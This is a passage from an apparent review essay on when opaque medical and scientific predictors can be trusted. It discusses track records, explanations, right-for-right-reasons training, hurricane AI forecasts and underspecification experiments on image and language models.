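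Reliabilism faces a difficulty that epistemologists call the generality problem. Any single output belongs to many processes at once, and these can differ in reliability. "Hans answers a question" is an unreliable process, while "Hans answers a question whose answer the person in front of him knows" is a very reliable one. Durán and Jongsma encounter the problem when they remark that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Anyone who calls a predictor reliable has to say where it is reliable, and reliabilism provides no rule for choosing the place.

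They also distinguish believing an output from acting on it. An algorithm may reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both believe the algorithm and want to be safe, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They can't learn from the algorithm's record how to weigh an unnecessary treatment against a late one.

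### Explanations attached to black boxes

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that the available explanations are neither easy to provide nor accurate. If they were both, hospitals could have them along with the record, and the argument that measured accuracy is enough would lose much of its point. The paper distinguishes interpretable models from explainable systems, which people often confuse. An interpretable model produces the output itself and is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of weighted factors. An explainable system, in the paper's usage, keeps the black box and adds a second algorithm that imitates its outputs in simpler terms.

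The second algorithm learns from the black box's outputs, so at best it provides a rule that gives similar answers. The answers can't all match, or the black box would be unnecessary. Babic and colleagues call what the user gets from the second algorithm "ersatz understanding".

The two skin programs give the same output on 99.8% of photographs in the training distribution. An explaining algorithm could therefore imitate the marker reader almost perfectly with a rule about the lesion's shape and colour. The explanation given to the doctor would closely match the program's outputs but wrongly attribute them to the lesion instead of the ink.

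Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a simple explanation can make doctors overconfident. A rule that every device must be explainable would also push developers away from complex models in fields such as image recognition, where those models tend to be the most accurate. They want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices, since a doctor who prescribes an approved drug usually relies on the approval and may know nothing about the trial behind it. Some explanation methods do better than others, and experiments are needed to find out how well each one does.

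Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a program decides which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would use an interpretable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy, because the people affected are owed a procedure they can inspect. This concern is about fairness, so a better record of accuracy would not resolve it.

### Where the accuracy is measured

Much of the disagreement with D'Amour and colleagues is about what "accuracy" means. They distrust the held-out score, and London does not rely on it either. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token would have passed its held-out test but failed London's requirements at the first new hospital, even if no one had examined how it worked.

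A difference remains over conditions that nobody has met yet. A trial covers only the circumstances that arise during it, while a stress test can deliberately create others, for example by drawing ink on a photograph. If the clinics in a trial all mark only suspicious lesions, the marker reader will do well in every one of them, and its record will accurately describe its performance there. Someone who relies on records alone won't discover that it depends on the ink until a clinic changes its marking habits. Whether accuracy usually carries over to new conditions is an empirical question, and by advising people to probe for breakdowns, London concedes that they can't assume it does.

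### The hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting experts now rely on a predictor that they can't explain. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts a storm's path and its intensity, meaning the strength of its winds. Its traditional models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's model instead learned from past weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to the company's research announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026). It uses data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, which forecasters had thought far too coarse for predicting intensity. According to the company, why the model does so well at that resolution is an open research question.

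Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that not knowing why an answer is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable" (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). They use the model anyway. The NHC brought AI models into its operations in June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's to some of the blends of models that guide its forecasts. Dan Brown, the centre's head of operations, named DeepMind's model as one of the best-performing aids for track and intensity (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

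On storms from 2023 and 2024 that were already over when the model was tested, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A referee for *Nature*, whose report accompanies *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, 2026), also checked the model's live forecasts. The referee wrote that live forecasting is much harder than the usual machine-learning tests, and that the model still beat existing models at forecasting intensity.

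The model had the best track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season, its first in live use. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model also beat the NHC's official intensity forecast at most lead times. The official forecasters had the model's output as one of their sources while they worked.

The 2026 results are more mixed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The AI model had a lower track error, the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, than every other publicly available model. At five days, its error was up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. It only matched the official forecast on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, the NHC's own forecasting aid, which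 combines the strongest models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. HCCA puts the case for track records into practice, because it adjusts its inputs according to their performance rather than how they work.

Hurricane Isaias was a more public test of the model in October. Traditional models first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore near Destin, and three days ahead it forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Its forecast of the storm's strength was less accurate than the NHC's blend.

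Hurricane forecasting offers close to ideal conditions for judging a predictor by its record. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a new forecast every six hours during an active hurricane, and the storm's actual path is known within five days. The forecast has no effect on the storm. Every year the NHC publishes scores for its own forecasts alongside those of the models. The report for 2025, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), is 85 pages long.

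The people who scored the forecasts are not entirely independent. James Franklin, the retired NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 scores, is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), as are Cangialosi and Martinez. This is less worrying because scoring takes little judgement, and anyone with the forecasts and the storm's path can measure the distance between them.

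### When a track record misleads

Even here, the record contains fewer separate tests than the number of forecasts suggests. A storm that lasts ten days yields about 40 forecasts, but a model that has the steering winds wrong will probably make similar errors in many of them, so the number of separate tests is closer to the number of storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms in 2026, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The 30% lead of early September therefore dates from before the season's first Atlantic hurricane, and storms in the busy Pacific must have contributed much of it. Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, warned in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that judging a new model takes a long time and that one storm proves little.

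A predictor's accuracy on one quantity may also be no guide to its accuracy on another. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones about as well as Google DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a forecast based only on what storms usually do. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate storm strength. Someone who had trusted the European model on strength because its track forecasts were excellent would have prepared for weaker storms than the ones that came.

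The score also has to measure what users need. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's track errors were by far the lowest. But its forecasts shifted from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east and, in Franklin's view, settled on the right track sooner. People who order an evacuation can't reverse it every six hours, and Local 10 notes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. The *Nature* referee raised a related problem. Scoring only the cases in which every model made a forecast inflates the score of a model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts.

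An accuracy record also applies only to the version that was tested. Google DeepMind began using an update in October 2025 and increased the number of scenarios per storm from 50 to 1,000 for the 2026 season. Developers of AI models can issue updates within weeks. Each update may be an improvement, but its reputation at first rests on the record of earlier versions.

Medicine lacks several advantages that forecasters have. A skin clinic biopsies the lesions that a program flags and sends the other patients home. It learns about false alarms within days, but about missed melanomas perhaps years later, or never. Doctors also act on predictions, which changes the outcomes, as the asthma patients show. If a high-risk patient survives, the program may have misjudged the risk, or the treatment may have saved the patient. Counting right and wrong answers can't distinguish these cases, which is one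 reason London asks for trials.

### The case for interpretable models, and London's answer

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard use London's phrase to argue that putting accuracy first can be a lethal prejudice too. They agree that the comparison with aspirin and lithium is a powerful reply to anyone who would ban black boxes altogether, and they share the doubts about explanations added afterwards. But they object that a program helps patients only through the doctors who use it.

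Doctors may ignore a program they don't understand. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the general tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well. Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that this is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque. They also cite interviews by Cai and colleagues (2019) in which some pathologists wanted software only to draw their eye to suspicious regions and didn't mind if it wasn't very accurate.

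A less accurate program could lead to more correct decisions if doctors followed it more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque program is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half their cases. An interpretable one is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in 90% of their cases. If doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, their final decisions are right 87.5% of the time with the opaque program and 90.8% with the interpretable one.

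London has a good answer, having already called in 2019 for trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under existing care. If the interpretable program leads to better decisions, such a trial will show it, and the program will be preferable by London's own standard. Hatherley and colleagues write as though the case for accuracy assumed that a better technical score must mean healthier patients. That is a fair criticism of people who rely on the score alone, but London also requires evidence of patient outcomes. London could add that doctors' habits can change. In the example, the opaque program leads to better decisions once doctors follow it in more than 72% of cases.

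The hurricane forecasters are some evidence that this happens. They are experts who adopted the model within a season even though they find it opaque. They also saw its scores accumulate from storm to storm, which few doctors can do with a diagnostic program.

Hatherley and colleagues also mention briefly that choosing between accuracy and interpretability may be unnecessary. Rudin has argued that the trade-off is a myth, particularly for data with meaningful features such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and that a readable model lets its makers find mistakes and improve it. London can consistently accept this, since the charge of lethal prejudice applies only to choosing a less accurate model.

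The two sides disagree most when no trial exists. Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain beforehand which kind of program will help patients more, so laboratory accuracy should not decide the choice. London would run a trial to find out. But Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI-based medical devices had entered the US market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, and usually no clinical trial.

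## The view that a predictor must be right for the right reasons

Someone who knows what a program relies on can work out what it will do in untested conditions. A clinic that learns its skin program relies on ink marks can predict what will happen if nurses stop marking lesions, or if a patient arrives with a pen stain next to a mole. Pfungst could predict Hans's mistakes in the same way once he knew that the horse was watching the questioner.

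On this third view, a predictor is credible because it relies on the right things, and its good behaviour is only evidence that it does. The strongest argument for the view is that knowing what a predictor relies on gives us grounds to trust it in cases nobody has tested. This assumes that it will rely on the same things in those cases. Even if it does, it can still be wrong, as when a program that bases its diagnosis only on the lesion fails because a new camera blurs the picture.

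### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the view into a training method. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. A rule can meet one of these last two conditions but not the other. A program may find a sign of cancer that generalises well but that no dermatologist has noticed, and experts can be wrong, as the surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy were.

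In their method, an expert marks the inputs that should not matter in each training example, such as the pixels that show a hospital's metal token. Training then looks for the network with the lowest value of

$$L=\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

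Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the inputs (such as pixels) and $k$ over the possible answers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct answer for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to answer $k$. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, which grows as the probability of the correct answer falls.

The second term was new. The derivative measures how much the network's outputs would change if the input $x_{nd}$ changed very slightly. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 if not, so the term penalizes sensitivity only to marked inputs. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, which makes its outputs vary more smoothly. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

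The method does not reward sensitivity to relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. When a network is confident, a slight change even to a relevant pixel should hardly affect its answer.

Engineers normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by held-out accuracy. Ross and colleagues advise against this because a network that uses a shortcut in the training data may score best if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. They instead raise $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

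### Two rules for the same pictures

Ross and colleagues first tried the method on toy pictures of five by five pixels in four colours. In every picture of the first class, the four corner pixels have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the second class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every picture correctly from the corners alone or from the top row alone.

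Without the penalty, the network consistently learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights, so retraining it with new seeds did not reveal that a second rule existed. The corner rule may be easier to learn, because four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24.

When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training step included some of them. Over a wide range of settings in between, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

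Ross and colleagues also recovered the second rule without an expert's marks. They trained one network, marked the pixels to which it was most sensitive, and trained another with a penalty on those pixels. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. A third, with a penalty on both sets of pixels, did no better than guessing. They suggest letting an expert choose among the accurate networks in such a series.

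The toy pictures don't determine which rule is right, so a person has to choose. In another of their experiments, where the right rule is obvious, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit. The network was 55% accurate on test images with random shades, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to about 96%.

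### What has become of the penalty

The penalty limits the network's sensitivity to the marked input only at the training examples, so the network can still depend on that input elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position was supposed to matter. The boundary between the two classes ran almost vertically past every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved overall. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary but could make the network too smooth to learn the task well.

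Heo and colleagues instead alter the marked inputs during training and require the network to get the answer right anyway. This works less well when there are very many irrelevant inputs, because training can't cover every way of altering them. They got their best results by combining the two methods.

Other researchers changed how the penalty measures reliance. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the network's greatest sensitivity within a region around each example. One of their tests used photographs of skin lesions, some with a patch that tended to appear beside harmless ones. Each network's accuracy on its worst group of photographs was 52% with no penalty, 63% with the 2017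 penalty and 78% with one version of the new penalty. The 2017 penalty also lowered average accuracy from 82% to 73%, apparently because it made the network less sensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. The new version raised the average to 87%.

A more recent comparison had less encouraging results. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to appear with the item, or a tint over the whole image. Penalising sensitivity outside the clothing, or rewarding sensitivity within it, increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the item, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average.

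Training the networks on images showing only the clothing did better, with gains of up to 4.8 points. It helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. Engineers usually don't have such images, so even these modest gains may be larger than they would get in practice.

The networks had learned to produce better-looking explanations without changing their behaviour nearly as much. Ross and colleagues had assumed that correcting a faithful explanation would also correct the behaviour. But training can weaken the link between explanation and behaviour, because it rewards any change that improves the explanation. Changing the network's inputs is a more direct way to change what it relies on.

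### Whether reasons matter once behaviour is fixed

All of these methods use reasons as a means to better behaviour. Some scientists also treat a network's reasons as clues to how nature works. They train the network on data from nature and use an explanation method to find what it relies on. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference from the network to nature fails even when the network and the explanation are both perfect.

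Let $f$ be the phenomenon, $h$ the model and $g$ the explanation. A reliability check compares the outputs of $h$ with those of $f$, and a faithfulness check compares $g$ with $h$. Neither compares the inner workings of $h$ with those of $f$. Oh and Jin work through three cases, and in each the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range than in the one before.

In the first, the agreement holds only on data like the training data. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations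 were faithful, but they presented the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. People needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to recognize that relying on the markers was a mistake.

In the second case, the shortcut works in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin's possible example is how staff position the patient, which had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of DeGrave's data sets. Suppose one model relies on signs of the disease and another on the patient's position, and the two cues always agree. The models' predictions, and therefore their records, are identical. If the cues disagree at another hospital, we are back in the first case. Otherwise, the records remain identical.

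One sick patient in a healthy patient's position would show whether the predictor relies on the disease or the position, but by assumption no such patient appears. Researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require them to already know something about the disease or the ward.

In the third case, the model takes no shortcut and agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, but it may still work differently inside. Sullivan gives a fitting example in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, although she uses it for another purpose. One program finds the factorial of 7 by multiplying upwards from 1, keeping a running product of 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Another starts from 7 and puts off each multiplication until it has found the factorial of the next number down. Both return 5,040, and they agree on every other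 whole number.

Suppose nature works like the first program and a scientist's model works like the second. The model is perfectly reliable, and a faithful explanation of it correctly describes a procedure that nature doesn't use. A colleague's model that happens to work as nature does is equally reliable, and its explanation is equally faithful. The colleague's belief about nature is true, but only by luck, since the same evidence would have supported a false one.

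One reply is to build the phenomenon's known structure into the model, so that training can only find models organised in the right way. The marks in Ross's method are a small example of such outside knowledge. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly. But the scientist supplied the structure, so the explanation is not a discovery, and the model can still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon. Oh and Jin also accept that a built-in constraint can stop a model from using the patient's position as a proxy for the disease, which is most of what a hospital wants from it.

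### Learning about the world from a model

A scientist who has only the model and its explanation cannot close Oh and Jin's gap. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues similarly from statistics that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships in the observed data, so good predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to identify the mechanism. The explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, which experiments or established theory must then support.

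Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's opacity. Her first example is a fully transparent model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Limited evidence that they play a part in real cities came only years later.

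She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer, so the link is fairly strong.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
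- The last guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. Given five images of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose. Here the link hardly exists.

The melanoma example is weaker than it looks. Medical evidence connects moles with cancer, but it doesn't show that a particular network bases its output on the mole, and in the ink experiment a network's output also depended on pen marks. Sullivan partly allows for this by asking for a rough check of which parts of an image the network uses, to rule out substitutes such as the snow behind a wolf. Her account requires knowing the network's main cues, but not its finer details.

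In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan adds that a model need not resemble its subject to be informative. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about him as an ordinary one if the viewer knows the colours are inverted. Oh and Jin reply that this knowledge, like the rest of the evidence linking a model to its subject, comes from outside the model.

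Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misidentified the difficulty. According to Jensen, these networks are grounded in data from the start, but scientists do not know what causes the patterns, a problem of "mechanism uncertainty". This fits Deep Patient better than the comparison with Schelling does. Schelling knew how his coins produced segregation but lacked evidence about real cities, whereas Deep Patient's makers had plenty of evidence about real patients but did not know why the patterns held.

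### Relying on a prediction

A hospital that only wants correct diagnoses has different needs from a scientist. Oh and Jin grant the reliabilist view that a record of true results can justify a person in believing a model's prediction without any account of why it is right. If a predictor gave the right answer on every input, a difference in its inner workings would give its users no reason to distrust the answers. People trust a pocket calculator, for example, even though it does not add the way a schoolchild does.

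It is easy to confuse the demand that a predictor depend on the disease, and not on the ink, the marker or the patient's position, with the demand that it work the way the disease itself works. Someone who wants to rely on a diagnosis needs the first, because it affects how the predictor performs in untested cases. Only someone who wants to learn about the disease from the model needs the second.

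Nobody can check every input, so a real hospital can never rule out Oh and Jin's first two cases. The case of patient positioning is the best argument for inspecting reasons. No amount of testing on available patients would expose the shortcut, but a faithful explanation would reveal it, and any radiologist would know that the patient's position is not the disease. This knowledge comes from outside the model, as Oh and Jin insist, but a hospital already has it. Whether today's explanation methods are faithful enough for this is a separate question.

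Reasons can also matter to people for their own sake. When dialysis machines are rationed, for example, a patient who is refused treatment may fairly object to the grounds for the refusal, even if better grounds would have led to the same decision.

### When someone changes the predictor

Two predictors that now give the same outputs may respond differently to further training. Developers routinely update their models or adapt them to new tasks, so even a user who cares only about behaviour has some reason to care how a model produces its outputs.

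Kepler, for example, described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a network that predicted orbits very accurately, but its predictions of the forces on the planets followed a nonsensical law. Networks that did better on this kind of test also did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the network failed to represent gravity even with 20 billion tokens (small units of data) of training data.

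*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a pair of networks that comes close to Oh and Jin's third case. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything it does. One draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by picking the variants they liked. The researchers trained the other in the usual way to draw exactly the same skull. The bred network has separate parts for recognisable features, while the trained one is a patchwork. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas changing single weights in the trained network mostly distorts the picture.

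In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether this matters for further training. Their simplest task was the V-shaped function $y=|x|$. They built some networks by hand so that one weight set the slope on both sides, and trained others from scratch to produce the same curve. They then repeatedly trained all the networks on the right half only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built networks preserved the left half of the curve much better, because a change on one side carried over to the other and was later undone on both. The bred picture networks had a similar advantage over trained copies.

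These networks are tiny, and people built or bred the well-organised ones, so the size of the effect in a diagnostic program is uncertain. The advantage also depended on how far the new slope was from the old one. When the gap was too large, further training could break the symmetry of even the hand-built networks.

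## Do equally accurate predictors behave differently in use?

In theory, predictors that score equally on a held-out test can behave very differently on unfamiliar cases. To find out whether full-size networks do so in practice, researchers train the same pipeline many times and compare the resulting predictors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* turned this idea into a protocol and applied it to images, language, hospital records and genes. Its predictors date from around 2020, so their scores are outdated, but the protocol works for any kind of predictor.

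### The retraining protocol

Engineers run one training pipeline many times on the same data, changing only the random seed or some small choice that nobody expects to matter. They check that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out score. Then they run every model on stress tests, which may compare accuracy across groups of patients, use altered or newly collected inputs, or check whether an edit that shouldn't matter changes the output.

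D'Amour and colleagues examine the results in three ways. They compare the spread of the copies' stress-test scores with the spread of their held-out scores. They also calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both tests put the copies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the correlation were high, engineers could keep the copy with the best held-out score. Finally, the researchers check whether some copies handle the cases differently or were just lucky with the test questions.

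Changing the random seed produces only a few of the predictors that a pipeline could return, so the protocol probably underestimates how much they can differ. It also can't detect a shortcut that all the resulting predictors share.

### Photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on it with different random seeds. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs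 and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones.

They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The copies shared their pretraining, the long first stage of training, on 300 million images, and differed only in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a network to its task. ObjectNet, the last test in the table, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
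|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

How much performance varied between copies of a network depended heavily on the test. D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on ordinary photographs, but the table supports one order of magnitude at most, and much less for brightness. Although the larger network was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on altered contrast and ObjectNet, and less on pixelated photographs.

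Held-out scores were little help in choosing a copy. On the corrupted photographs, no correlation with the held-out score was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, so picking the BiT copy with the best held-out score would have helped somewhat.

Copies of a model with similar average accuracy can still give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs on average, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Most of these disagreements cancel out in each copy's average accuracy, which is why the standard deviations across copies are so small for ObjectNet.

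### Telling a real difference from luck

A spread of 0.2 points could be due to chance. Copies make their mistakes on different pictures, so one will score highest on any finite test even if all of them are equally good in the long run. D'Amour and colleagues estimated the effect of chance with a permutation test. For ObjectNet, this compares the observed spread with the spread that would arise if the errors fell at random among the copies. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a spread at least as large as the observed one.

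On ordinary photographs, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.47, so chance is enough to explain why some copies had slightly better held-out scores than others. Chance is a poor explanation for the differences on ObjectNet, where the p-value was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and even lower for BiT.

The same kind of test gave a much weaker result for a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained ten copies and compared their accuracy on patients of each skin type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). In small groups, the copies' accuracies can differ widely by chance, since one case in a group of 109 changes accuracy by almost one percentage point. The researchers therefore shuffled the skin-type labels among the cases many times and measured how much the copies' accuracies differed within the resulting random groups.

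| Skin type | Cases | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise easily accounts for the variation in types II, III and V. Type IV is the exception, but it is weak evidence, because even if only noise were at work in all four groups, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, which seems right. The summary's claim of substantial variation in every domain is stronger than the results for this network support.

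The evidence is better for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The researchers trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the difference in spread remained after the researchers accounted for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but they differed markedly in how well they matched it on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk would refer different people depending on which copy it used.

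### Sentences with their words swapped

The widest differences appear in language tasks. In natural language inference, a predictor reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A common shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. HANS, a stress test by McCoy and other linguists, contains sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. In one pair, a doctor is paid by an actor in the first sentence and pays the actor in the second, so the sentences share words but differ in meaning.

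McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model widely used at the time. The copies began from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93% of questions on average.

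On HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as a doctor visiting a lawyer and a lawyer visiting a doctor, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, while guessing would get 50%. Some seeds therefore produced copies that failed completely, but none produced a copy that handled these sentences well.

This variation was mostly in one of HANS's six main categories, where words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores there ranged from 5% to 55%, while scores in the other five were fairly consistent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that one group of copies used syntax and was fairly successful, while the other treated sentences almost as unordered bags of words. Later researchers recovered nearly the same two groups without looking at HANS scores, by checking whether one copy's weights could be gradually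 changed into another's without a large rise in error along the way. This was usually possible within a group but not between the groups, which rules out luck with the test questions as the reason for the split.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, giving 100 copies with standard scores between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between the standard score and the HANS score was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27). The correlation was similarly low on most other stress tests, though it reached about 0.4 on sentences with spelling errors. A copy's score on one stress test also gave little indication of its scores on most of the others.

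In the same 100-copy design, predictors differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes. The task was to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, when one is identified by a profession. All copies were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a copy's preference for "he" or "she" and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of system. Copies from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so the seed used in pretraining still had an effect after fine-tuning.

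BERT is still this unstable when researchers retrain it. In *UNMASK* (2026), copies trained with three different seeds averaged 9.5% on HANS's word-overlap category, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The standard deviation for HANS as a whole was only 1.7 points, so the instability would not have been visible in the overall score. Five methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts raised the category average to between 27% and 55%, but the standard deviation also rose, to between 13 and 19 points. Three seeds are too few to measure the spread precisely, but an engineer who chose one of these methods for its average could easily end up with a copy that had hardly improved.

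### Hospital routines and genes

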